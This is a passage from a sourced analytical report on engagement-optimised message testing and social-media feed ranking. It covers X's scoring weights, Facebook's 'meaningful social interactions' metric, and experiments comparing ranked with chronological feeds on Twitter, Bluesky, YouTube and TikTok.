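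Testing for clicks and testing for persuasion can therefore pick different messages from the same drafts. The evidence fits this, since negative words raised clicks at Upworthy while neither negativity nor anger reliably made an advert more persuasive. But the Upworthy tests used headlines and the advert tests used videos, with different people in different years. A better study would measure both clicks and persuasion for the same messages.

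Persuasion tests can also miss affective polarisation. Swayable asked respondents about candidates, but not how they felt towards the other party's voters. If an attack advert won votes but also increased polarisation, the campaign would see only the gain in votes.

Publishers who test headlines can reply that they give readers what they choose. They have a point, because the alternative is usually an editor's guess. Shulman and colleagues showed professional writers, many of them journalists, six pairs of *Washington Post* headlines and asked which headline in each pair had won. The writers got about half right, no better than chance. Testing can also help serious journalism if it teaches reporters to write more plainly for less patient readers.

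However, readers decide quickly whether to click, before they know what the article contains. If a headline attracts them by leaving out the main fact, their click shows that they were curious but not whether they were glad to have read the article. People also click on things they would rather avoid. Claire Robertson told PsyPost that during the Covid pandemic she kept returning to bad news although "I knew it made me feel bad". In their study, Robertson and her colleagues make no claim about how Upworthy's readers felt, because the archive records only views and clicks.

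The defence works well for plain wording, where a reader loses nothing by clicking. It works less well for headlines that withhold information, and hardly at all for an email disguised as a reply, because the recipient never chose to open a fundraising appeal.

### AI-written messages in the 2026 midterms

Message testing was widespread before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Hewitt and colleagues report that the testing company Swayable tested adverts in 20 of the 36 closest House races in 2022, up from 6 of 30 in 2018. In *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026*, Swayable says it ran tests for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025.

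CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that some campaigns also tried AI texting to learn what more voters thought and, in some cases, to win them over. Strategists disagreed about where the technology was most useful, according to an August briefing from Campaigns & Elections. Campaigns keep most of their experiments private, so there is little public evidence on how often they tested AI-written messages against one another, or which messages did best.

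AI could make testing more powerful by making drafts cheaper. If messages vary as much as the adverts in Hewitt and colleagues' study, the best of five would be about 60% more persuasive than average, and the best of 50 would be more than twice as persuasive as average. Finding the best of 50 takes many more respondents, because the apparent winner in a small test is often just lucky. Cheap drafts would therefore most help campaigns that can afford large tests. They would also make it easier to send contradictory messages to different audiences.

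The style of the drafts would still depend on the target. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to rewrite neutral news headlines to attract more readers. Without a control against clickbait, its headlines tended to exaggerate, leave out information, and use emotional triggers and provocative questions. Other researchers have begun using Upworthy's old results to teach language models what audiences click on, as in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026).

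## How a feed turns predicted engagement into a ranking

A feed chooses among thousands of posts every time somebody opens the app, while a publisher testing headlines chooses between only four or five versions. X, formerly Twitter, has published an unusual amount of detail about how its "For You" feed chooses posts, so it is a good example to follow from start to finish.

### From thousands of posts to one screen

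The software first collects candidate posts. In 2023, X's recommender gathered up to about 1,500 posts per visit, according to Amnesty International's technical explainer *UK* (2025). About half came from accounts the user followed. To find posts by strangers, X's current software represents each user and each post as a list of numbers and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's.

The feed then discards posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that come from blocked accounts. For each remaining post, a model estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions. Documentation from X (2026) lists 15 of them, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, blocking its author and reporting it. The model scores every post separately, so a post's score doesn't depend on which others are in the batch.

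The software combines these predictions into one score per post, sorts the posts by score, and finally checks them for spam, violence and deleted material. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code that X released in August 2026, reports that the software selects 50 posts and shows 35. The spare posts replace any that these checks remove.

X also records what the user does next and uses these records as training data. If the model gave a post a 3% chance of a reply, the log shows whether the user replied. Retraining adjusts the model until about 3 in 100 of the posts with that prediction get a reply. For this, the model only has to find features that posts with many replies have in common, and it doesn't need any concept of provocation.

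### The scoring formula

The score is a weighted sum of the predictions:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Twitter published its weights in 2023, which made it the first major social media platform to do so, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* These are the main ones, as Amnesty International lists them:

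| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Retweet | 1 |
| Open the conversation, then like or reply | 11 |
| Visit the author's profile, then like or reply | 12 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply, and get a response from the author | 75 |
| Negative feedback, such as "show less", a mute or a block | −74 |
| Report the post | −369 |

Twitter stored the weights separately from the code because staff changed them often, and it updated the published file soon after the release. That may be why *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023) values a reply at 27 retweets, twice the value in this table.

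Suppose the software is choosing between a holiday photograph and a provocative claim about immigration. It predicts a 10% chance that the user will like the photograph and a 0.2% chance of a reply. For the claim, it predicts a 4% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply. The photograph should therefore get two and a half times as many likes as the claim but only a tenth as many replies.

| Weight of a reply | Photograph | Provocative claim |
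|---|---|---|
| 0.5, the same as a like | 0.050 + 0.001 = **0.051** | 0.020 + 0.010 = **0.030** |
| 13.5, as in 2023 | 0.050 + 0.027 = **0.077** | 0.020 + 0.270 = **0.290** |

The photograph ranks first if replies and likes count equally, but the claim ranks first by a wide margin under the 2023 weights. The claim comes first whenever the weight on a reply is above about 1.7. The predictions are the same in both rows, so the company has reversed the order by changing one number in a settings file.

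The negative weights can reverse the order again. If the user were also 0.3 percentage points more likely to give negative feedback on the claim, its score would drop by 0.222 to 0.068, just below the photograph's. A formula like this can demote provocative posts if people who dislike them press "show less" instead of arguing.

JOPR explains that these weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not counts of what other people have already done. In 2026, X's weights were 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report, which some users misread as meaning that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports and replies are also much rarer than likes and need larger weights to affect the order, so a reply weight of 13.5 doesn't mean that Twitter thought a reply was 27 times as valuable as a like.

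Amnesty International argues that X's formula helped spread false claims about the killer of three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024, before racist riots broke out. It found no evidence that the ranking model assessed a post's potential harm, and objected that the penalty for reports typically takes effect only after a post has gone viral. The second objection is too strong, because the model can predict reports before anyone makes them if similar posts drew reports in the past, though it may miss a new rumour that looks like ordinary breaking news. Amnesty acknowledges that people use X more in a crisis and share posts with one another, so it can't tell from the code how much of the spread the ranking caused.

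### What X changed after 2023

The 2023 model had about 48 million parameters and used thousands of features, many of them designed by hand. X says it has since removed every hand-designed feature. Its new model, adapted from the Grok language model, uses the sequence of posts that a user has liked, replied to or shared. X still combines the model's predictions in a weighted sum.

An earlier release of X's code in 2026 appeared to leave out the weights, according to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. X included them in August, along with its filters and more of its ranking code, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Outsiders still can't confirm that the public code matches what runs on X's servers.

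By then, the model was making about sixty predictions per post. A like still had a weight of 0.5, but the weight of a reply had fallen from 13.5 to 5, and copying a post's link had a weight of 20. X had also begun to count the predicted time a user would spend looking at a post, at 0.004 per second. With these weights, ten predicted seconds of looking add as much to a post's score as an 8% chance of a like. The Knight First Amendment Institute had praised Twitter in 2023 for apparently leaving viewing time out, because people can't help staring at trashy posts that they would never share.

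X adjusts the score after adding it up. It multiplies the score of an author's second post in the same feed by 0.625, and the multiplier for later posts gradually falls to 0.25. It also multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the account that posted it.

In July 2026 X also raised the reply weight for original posts by friends, meaning people who follow each other. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, explained the change after a study linked X's ranking to "ragebait", posts designed to make people angry. He said that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait and that "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content", according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*.

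Bier called the change a "15x boost", but JOPR found that X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, making the weight four times as large. In the example above, the August weights alone would give the photograph 0.06 and the claim 0.12, so the claim would still rank higher. If a friend had posted the photograph and a stranger had posted the claim, both would score 0.09. Bier also said that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude, but Engadget's writer, whose feed was still full of it, doubted this.

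X has continued to change the weights. Mick, a user who read a later release, reports in *X AI Algorithm Update* that a like is now worth 0.708 and that the penalty for "not interested" has grown from −43.2 in August to −55.72. X has also written a rule that removes the points for predicted replies from posts it labels as designed to attract replies, but Mick couldn't confirm that the rule is active.

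### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Messing quotes a post in which Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, noted how heavily Twitter's 2023 formula favoured replies and called it "very similar to MSI for FB". MSI stands for "meaningful social interactions", the goal Facebook adopted for its feed in January 2018.

Mark Zuckerberg said at the time that the feed should help people connect with friends and family, because research suggested that this was better for their well-being than passively watching videos or reading articles. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Internal documents later showed a commercial reason as well. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported in The Wall Street Journal in September 2021 that the company was worried because comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017.

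Facebook measured its progress with a points system. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text was worth 5, and a significant comment or reshare was worth 30. Interactions between people who were close earned more. Before any such increase, a post with 100 likes got 100 points, while one with 10 likes and 10 significant comments got 310, whether the comments were friendly or hostile.

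Staff soon warned that the change was making Facebook an angrier place. Researchers at the company wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and that publishers and political parties were adapting to the new ranking. Data scientists proposed removing the extra weight that the feed gave to posts likely to be reshared through long chains of users. Facebook did this for civic and health information. According to an internal account of a meeting in 2020, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend it to other subjects if that materially reduced meaningful social interactions, the metric behind the original change.

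Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in The Washington Post in October 2021 that Facebook began counting every emoji reaction, including the angry one, as five likes in 2017, before the new goal existed. A staff member warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

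Facebook lowered the weight of a reaction to four times that of a like in 2018, and later to one and a half times. In September 2020 it set the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent material, and were no less active. This is some of the best evidence that a single weight can change what a feed contains, because the company changed the weight and measured the result. However, the public knows about the result only from leaked summaries, which don't give the size of the effects.

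In response to the leaks, Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering at Facebook, told the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to deal with this. A spokesperson told the Post that Facebook was working to reduce the spread of content that gives people negative experiences, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, accused the Journal of deliberate mischaracterisation. Facebook also argued that political divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before it existed. That is a fair reply to those who blame Facebook for American polarisation, but it doesn't address the narrower finding about which posts the formula promoted.

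In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. For those posts, this reversed much of its 2018 change.

### How a ranker learns from its own choices

The points in these formulas come from users, but users can only react to posts that the software has shown them. Suppose two posts are equally interesting, and each gets a click from 2% of the people who notice it. By chance, the first post starts at the top of the list, where 6,000 people notice it, and the second starts near the bottom, where 3,000 do. The first gets 120 clicks and the second 60. A ranker that only counts clicks will score the first post twice as high and keep it at the top, where it will collect still more clicks.

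Engineers can estimate how many extra clicks a post gets from a high position and correct for them. This correction doesn't work for posts that the software never showed to anyone, because they have no clicks to correct. The usual remedy is to show some of these posts anyway, as a bandit algorithm does when it explores. X's August code can lift one post to around fifteenth place in the feed if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers and fewer than 1,000 people have seen it. Messing notes that the response to a post in its first few minutes strongly affects who sees it later.

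A ranker can also create a feedback loop when its predictions are accurate. If a user tends to reply to posts that infuriate them, better predictions will bring them more of those posts, and their replies will confirm the predictions. Correcting for a post's position in the feed won't stop this, because the predictions are already accurate and the company has chosen to favor posts that get replies.

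### When the most extreme readers engage the most

The loop has a political effect if people with extreme views press "like" and "share" more often than everyone else, because their actions then count for more in the ranking that other people see. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) models this idea mathematically.

In the model, readers arrive one at a time at a ranked list of news items, and each reader clicks on one item. Higher-ranked items get more clicks. The truth about some issue is a point on a line, and readers' opinions and the news items are scattered around it in bell curves. More than half of readers prefer items from their own side of the truth.

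After clicking, a reader may "highlight" the item by liking or sharing it, but only if it is close to their own opinion. The probability that a reader is the type who highlights is

p = 1 − exp( −(1/2α) × z^(2α) )

where z is the reader's distance from the centre in standard deviations and α is at least 1. With α = 1, a reader exactly at the centre never highlights anything. The probability is 39% for a reader one standard deviation away and 86% at two.

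A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a click followed by a highlight adds 1 + η, where η is the reward for active engagement. The next reader sees the items in order of popularity. Suppose 40% of those who click on an extreme item highlight it, but only 10% of those who click on a central one do. With no reward, a click adds 1 to either item's popularity. With η = 10, a click adds an average of 5 to the extreme item's popularity and 2 to the central one's.

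Germano and colleagues prove that raising η increases engagement, but also misinformation and polarisation. Separate rankings for left and right readers polarise them further. A tax on likes and shares would give a profit-maximising platform a reason to choose a smaller η.

The result depends on how the model defines misinformation and polarisation. Misinformation is the distance between the truth and the items people click on. In the model, the truth always lies in the middle, so an extreme item is false by definition, and the model cannot represent a popular centrist error or an unpopular view that is correct. Polarisation is the distance between what the two sides click on, and readers in the model never change their minds.

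The researchers also compared survey answers in Italy and the United States from before and after Facebook's 2018 change, and concluded that the change contributed to ideological extremism and affective polarisation. One of their comparisons is between Facebook users and non-users, but people weren't randomly assigned to use Facebook, so something else that affected users differently around that time could explain part of the result.

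In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the model on real people. They first showed 432 Americans lists of ten news items in random order. Each list covered one event related to immigration, vaccination, climate change or gender policy, and labels marked the items as left, centre or right. Participants had to click one item and then say whether they would like or share it on social media.

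The three behavioural assumptions held up:

- **Position:** Each step up the list made an item about 9% more likely to get a click, so the top item had roughly twice the chance of an equally appealing one at the bottom.
- **Agreement:** People with extreme views chose items that matched their own position about 1.5 times as often as chance would predict. For people in the centre it was twice as often.
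- **Activity:** About half of the people at either extreme said they would like or share what they had read, compared with 30–40% of everyone else.

In the main experiment, 1,534 new participants saw lists that changed in response to earlier participants' choices. Some lists ranked items only by clicks and were the same for everyone. The others ranked items separately for left, centre and right readers, and counted a highlighted click 101 times as much as a plain one.

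When the ranking was personalised and used the engagement reward, left- and right-leaning participants clicked on extreme items from their own side about 20% more often, mostly in place of centrist news. Centrist participants' clicks did not change significantly. Strongly right-wing items rose from an average position of 7.7 in the shared list to 3.2 in the list for right-leaning readers. Centrist items, which ranked highest in the shared list with an average position of 2.4, fell to 5.5 for those readers.

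The clicked items became more extreme on all four topics, though not significantly on climate change, and the two sides moved further apart on every topic except gender. Each topic and ranking had only three separate lists, too few for a test that treats each list as one observation, but the results were still significant when D'Ignazi and colleagues grouped the clicks into blocks of 10 to 50.

The experiment tested personalisation and the engagement reward only together, so it can't show how much each contributed. In the researchers' simulations, either one alone made clicks more extreme and more divided, and personalisation had the larger effect. So a platform that cut its reward for comments and shares but kept a separate ranking for each side might remove less than half of the problem.

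The setting was also artificial. Participants had to choose a political story even if they would normally have scrolled past all ten, and they only said what they would like or share, with no friends watching. Real platforms give people many more ways to react, which D'Ignazi and colleagues think could make the effect stronger. But most people's feeds contain plenty of sport, jokes and family photographs, and people with extreme political views may not be the most active users on real platforms.

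## What engagement-based ranking shows people, compared with a time-ordered feed

To measure how ranking changes a feed, researchers have to know what the same person would have seen without it. Counting likes isn't enough, because angry posts may get more likes either because the software promotes them or because many people follow angry accounts. Researchers can separate these explanations by collecting both a ranked and a time-ordered feed for the same user, or by randomly assigning similar users to one feed or the other.

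### The same users' two Twitter feeds

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected engagement-based and time-ordered feeds from 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Participants installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets of their engagement-based feed and hid the page while doing so, to keep them from reading the tweets in advance. For the time-ordered feed, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Some people took part up to four times, which produced 1,730 pairs of feeds (Milli et al., 2023 preprint). On average, the two feeds had 2.35 of their ten tweets in common.

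Participants then answered questions about every tweet, with the two feeds mixed in random order. They judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed, and said how the tweet made them feel. If they considered a tweet political, they also said which side it leaned towards and whether it expressed anger, frustration or hostility towards the other side.

An earlier version of the paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives plain percentages:

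| Share of political tweets that | Chronological feed | Engagement-based feed |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed anger | 52% | 62% |
| Expressed hostility towards the other side | 38% | 46% |
| Came from the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| Came from the opposing side | 11% | 16% |

Among political tweets, the ranking amplified anger by about 19% and hostility by about 21%. It also showed people more tweets from their political opponents, which doesn't fit the common idea that a personalised feed hides the other side.

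Across tweets of all kinds, Milli and colleagues report that expressed anger was 0.47 standard deviations higher in the engagement-based feed than in the chronological one. The standard deviation here measures how much people's chronological feeds differ from one another. If anger follows a bell curve, an increase of that size would give an average chronological feed more anger than about 68% of chronological feeds. Sadness and anxiety rose by about half as much.

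Readers also felt angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations, with slight increases in sadness, anxiety and happiness. The researchers had predicted that the ranked feed would leave people happier and less angry, and this was their only main prediction that failed. They had reasoned that Twitter used A/B tests to find rankings that kept users coming back, and that people would come back to a feed that put them in a good mood.

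Readers may misjudge an author's tone, especially when they dislike the author's politics. Milli and colleagues therefore also used the language model GPT-4 to label the tweets, and found the same pattern. But the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and reading 20 tweets carefully for a survey is different from scrolling past them.

### What the users said they wanted to see

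For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see others like it on Twitter. Compared with tweets from the chronological feed, they rated those from the engagement-based feed slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on Twitter with the ranked feed. Choosing a feed by time spent in an A/B test would therefore have favored the engagement-based one, even though participants rated its political tweets lower.

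The researchers built a third feed for each person to see what a different ranking target might do. They scored a "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and a "no" as −1, and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly 20 tweets the person had rated. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and hostility than the engagement-based feed, and fewer strongly partisan tweets.

Ranking by stated preference reduced hostility almost entirely by removing attacks on the reader's own side. A Democrat's feed, for example, would lose Republican attacks on Democrats but keep about the same number of Democratic attacks on Republicans. Partisanship also fell mostly because the ranking dropped tweets by the other side. Ranking this way could therefore give people a calmer feed that agrees with them more.

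Milli and colleagues found a partial remedy. Many tweets had the same score, and the original method chose between them at random. When the researchers broke ties in favour of non-hostile tweets, the feed contained much less hostility and didn't show people more tweets from their own side.

These findings are exploratory. Twitter had picked about half of the available tweets for engagement, so the pool may have contained few of the polite tweets from opponents that users might have welcomed. The third feed relied on ratings people had already given. A platform would have to predict ratings for thousands of new posts from a few survey answers, and its predictions would sometimes be wrong.

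### Which political accounts gained visibility

In an earlier experiment on about two million users, Twitter and academic researchers found that Twitter's ranking amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues looked for the reason using data from Milli and colleagues' study. They matched each of the 188 right-leaning participants with a similar left-leaning one, and classified accounts as left, right or neutral by who followed them.

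The ranked feeds showed these 376 people tweets from about half as many accounts as their chronological feeds did, 11,800 compared with about 22,900. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter four months earlier, appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 participants and the ranked feeds of 179. Right-wing commentators such as Jack Posobiec and the Hodgetwins also gained a lot, while the satirical site The Onion, the Associated Press and *The New York Times* lost the most.

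Right-leaning accounts gained visibility among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. Efstratiou and colleagues then ran a regression on 2,667 accounts to see which characteristics went with a gain. Two stood out:

- **Agitating tweets:** Accounts gained more if a larger share of their tweets stirred up controversy or conflict. The average share was 30% for right-leaning accounts, 22% for left-leaning ones and 12% for neutral ones.
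- **Attention from Musk:** Musk had replied to or retweeted about 17% of the right-leaning accounts and 4% of the left-leaning ones. An account that he had interacted with reached 1.5 more of the 376 participants, on average, than a similar account that he hadn't.

After the researchers controlled for these differences, along with verification status, links and other features, right-leaning accounts had no advantage over neutral ones, but left-leaning accounts still lost visibility. Accounts that posted a larger share of political tweets also lost visibility, which suggests that the ranking favoured conflict more than politics.

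This explains part of the advantage but doesn't remove it. If a ranking favors accounts that the platform's owner talks to, and the owner mostly talks to one side, that side benefits whatever the software's stated purpose. The figures are also correlations, and Musk may have replied to some accounts because the ranked feed was already showing them to him.

Agitation was also hard to measure. A language model labelled the tweets, and it scored 0.7 out of 1 on a common measure of accuracy when checked against 200 that one of the researchers had labelled separately. The news organisations' losses may be partly due to the comparison with a chronological feed, which favours accounts that post often.

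The study's timing may also have mattered. On 14 February 2023, while Milli and colleagues were collecting data, the newsletter Platformer reported that Musk had created "a special system for showing you all his tweets first", in an article their preprint cites. The exact figures for Musk's account may therefore be a poor guide to Twitter before or after that month.

### An experiment with purpose-built feeds on Bluesky

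Researchers studying Twitter could not change the company's ranking. Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets outsiders build their own feeds, so William Brady and colleagues could write the ranking software themselves and decide who got it. They published the results in *Nature* in 2026 as *Redesigning Algorithms to Intervene on Social Norm Misperceptions During a National Election*.

Researchers recruited 2,000 American Bluesky users who identified as Democrats or Republicans, and randomly gave each person one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed imitated the engagement-based rankings of platforms such as X and Facebook, one was chronological, and one was designed to reduce the influence of extreme users. They analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week.

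The engagement-based feed contained more political, morally outraged and toxic posts than the chronological one. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the largest increases were in moral outrage and political content, with increases of roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school, puts the post-election increase in political posts at 57.3%, so the higher figure may apply only to outrage.

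These are relative increases. Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts contained political language, and 6% were toxic. If political posts made up 25 of every 100 in a chronological feed, a 57.3% increase would raise that to about 39.

The third feed, called "diversified extremity", ranked posts lower if they came from the few accounts that post the most and that engagement-based rankings tend to amplify. It showed people less toxic and outraged content than the engagement-based feed did. The university published two differing descriptions of how it worked. Kellogg Insight reports that the software made no decisions about content and only reduced the prominence of certain accounts, while the press release also lists lowering the probability of toxic posts among its design features. If the software used toxicity directly in its ranking, a fall in toxicity would be less surprising.

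After the election, participants who had this feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than those with the engagement-based feed did. This suggests that people don't need provocation to enjoy a platform, though enjoyment isn't the same as time spent, which also matters to an advertising company.

The engagement-based feed also made people think their network was more hostile to the other party. But they underestimated how acceptable others found toxic posts. Brady suggests this was because they saw many arguments under such posts and took them as a sign of disapproval.

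Hardly any participants engaged with toxic or outraged posts, and the engagement-based feed didn't significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. A small group can therefore fill other people's feeds with posts that most of them never react to. This fits the earlier model in which the most extreme readers influence the ranking most.

Because Brady and colleagues assigned the feeds at random, differences between the groups can't come from users' own preferences. But their engagement-based ranking imitated that of commercial platforms, which includes penalties and quality checks that theirs may have lacked. Bluesky's users also lean left, which may have affected how they reacted to Donald Trump's victory.

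### The values that X promotes

A feed can differ from what a person wants in more ways than anger and toxicity. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared X's "For You" feed with what users said they valued in life. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users who matched the population in ethnicity, gender and party, and collected their feeds with a browser extension.

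The study used a standard list of 19 values, including caring, tradition, achievement and protecting nature. Participants said how important each value was to them, and a language model trained on human ratings identified the values expressed in posts. The researchers then checked which posts from followed accounts were more likely to appear in "For You".

Compared with a time-ordered feed, X's engagement-based ranking showed more posts that expressed the values of tradition, obedience to rules and the security of society. It showed fewer posts about caring for others, dependability and concern for all people.

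Epstein and colleagues compared this pattern with each person's own values using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and 0 if they are unrelated. Posts from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. For the values that X amplified, the average was −0.15, which means the ranking had a slight tendency to amplify the values people cared about less.

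The mismatch was larger for Democrats. The same table shows how well the posts that participants liked, reposted and replied to matched their values:

| Correlation with the person's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values that X amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the person liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the person reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the person replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

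Epstein and colleagues suggest that the mismatch comes from the feedback loop in which angry replies bring a user more posts to argue with. Democrats may be more exposed to this loop because X has more posts that express Republicans' values.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only about 65 of these (6.8%) were replies. They say that nobody has yet tested the mechanism causally. Ziv Epstein says in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) that the party gap could come from the supply of right-wing content or from Democrats being more inclined to engage with posts they disagree with.

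The party gap could also arise without feedback from individual users. The amplification figures appear to be averages for the whole sample, so if X tilted the feed towards tradition and security for all users, the result would suit Republicans better than Democrats. A second round of the study found the same party gap, with correlations of −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* goes further than the paper by reporting that users engage more with disagreeable posts than agreeable ones. But likes and reposts made up more than 90% of the engagement recorded in the study, and both matched people's values fairly well. The study also didn't measure outrage, and a post about tradition may be friendly. It covered only posts from followed accounts, while "For You" contains many posts by strangers.

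### Whether users seek out such content themselves

The Twitter study partly supports a possible defense of engagement-based ranking, that people see hostile or extreme material mainly because they look for it. Even in the chronological feeds, which contained only accounts that people had chosen to follow, 38% of political tweets were hostile to the other side. The ranking raised that to 46%, so most of the hostility would have been there anyway.

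But users' choices don't explain the rest. Users didn't prefer the political tweets that the ranking picked, as they should have if it had simply picked the tweets they most wanted from the accounts they followed. People's choice of accounts isn't entirely their own either, because they tend to follow accounts that the ranked feed has already shown them.

The longest-running argument about choice concerns YouTube. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* quotes a 2018 essay in which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that viewers are never "hard core" enough for YouTube's recommendations. In Tufekci's account, videos of Trump rallies led to white supremacist rants, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons.

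In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) had a program watch the videos YouTube recommended, and scored them from −1 for the far left to +1 for the far right. As the program followed the recommendations, the average score moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for accounts trained on very left-wing videos, and from 0.77 to 0.79 for accounts trained on very right-wing ones. Recommendations became only slightly more extreme, and these accounts had started near the ends of the scale.

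People ignore most recommendations, so a program that accepts every one doesn't behave like a real viewer. For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2022), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues instead recorded what 1,181 Americans watched in 2020 and combined this with their survey answers. Most viewing of "alternative" and extremist channels came from a small group of people who already had high levels of racial and gender resentment. Many of them subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other websites. People who didn't subscribe rarely saw recommendations for these channels and rarely followed the ones they saw.

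Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues combined the two methods in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023). Their programs first watched the videos in a real person's history, each for half as long as the person had, so that YouTube would learn that person's tastes. One program then kept copying the person's viewing, while others chose only from YouTube's recommendations. The difference between them measures what the recommendations contributed beyond the person's own choices. On average, the programs that relied on recommendations watched less partisan material than the real people did, especially when the person watched a lot of it.

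This is strong evidence that, at least in recent years, YouTube has not led large numbers of ordinary viewers to extremism. It is weaker evidence about 2018, because YouTube changed its recommender in 2019, and Chen and colleagues think those changes may explain their result. They also found that subscribing led YouTube to recommend more videos from the same channels, so the platform still helped extremist channels keep their audiences.

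The YouTube and Twitter results can both be right, because the YouTube studies tested whether recommendations lead people to extreme channels, while the Twitter study tested whether ranking favors the angrier posts among those available. A ranking can favor angrier posts without showing anyone posts from extremists.

TikTok users have less control, since the "For You" page consists almost entirely of recommendations. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 323 week-long runs with automated accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. Most accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels, then six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. The researchers used three language models to classify the videos that had English transcripts, about a quarter of the more than 280,000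 recommendations.

Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content favourable to their own side than Democratic accounts did. Both groups saw more videos attacking the other party than supporting their own. Attacks also accounted for most of the difference in what each side saw from its opponents. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of the partisan videos shown to Democratic accounts, compared with 5.8% for anti-Republican videos shown to Republican accounts.

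Automated accounts have no political tastes, so they can't have sought out these videos after the first day. Ibrahim and colleagues also tried to predict the skew from public counts such as likes, comments, plays and followers, but the real skew was much larger than any of these could explain. TikTok may have relied on signals that outsiders can't see, or Republican creators may have supplied more videos that suited its system.

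The choice of starting videos may also have affected the results, because eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to elected officials, while the Republican ones leaned towards independent creators, whose audiences may have different habits. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, an earlier audit with 360 automated accounts, reached the opposite conclusion about YouTube, so a partisan tilt on one platform isn't a general feature of engagement-based ranking. The TikTok audit shows that the accounts received many attack videos, but it can't show how many more they received because of the ranking, since it had no chronological feed for comparison.

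## Whether engagement-based feeds change political attitudes

Since 2020, researchers have run several experiments to test whether changing people's feeds on Facebook, Instagram, X and Reddit changes their political attitudes. Most found no change in affective polarisation, and the rest found a small one.

Researchers usually report these effects in standard deviations. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, one of the experiments below, Stray and colleagues found that people rated their own side 40 points warmer than the other on the feeling thermometer. The standard deviation of this gap was 35 points, so an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is about 3.5 points.

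### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

Meta and a team of academics ran a group of experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. Each changed one feature of the feed.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea that people become polarised in echo chambers, where they mostly hear from their own side. It found that the median American Facebook user got 50% of what they saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 15% from the other side. The researchers then recruited 23,377 users and, for a random half, ranked everything from like-minded sources lower for three months.

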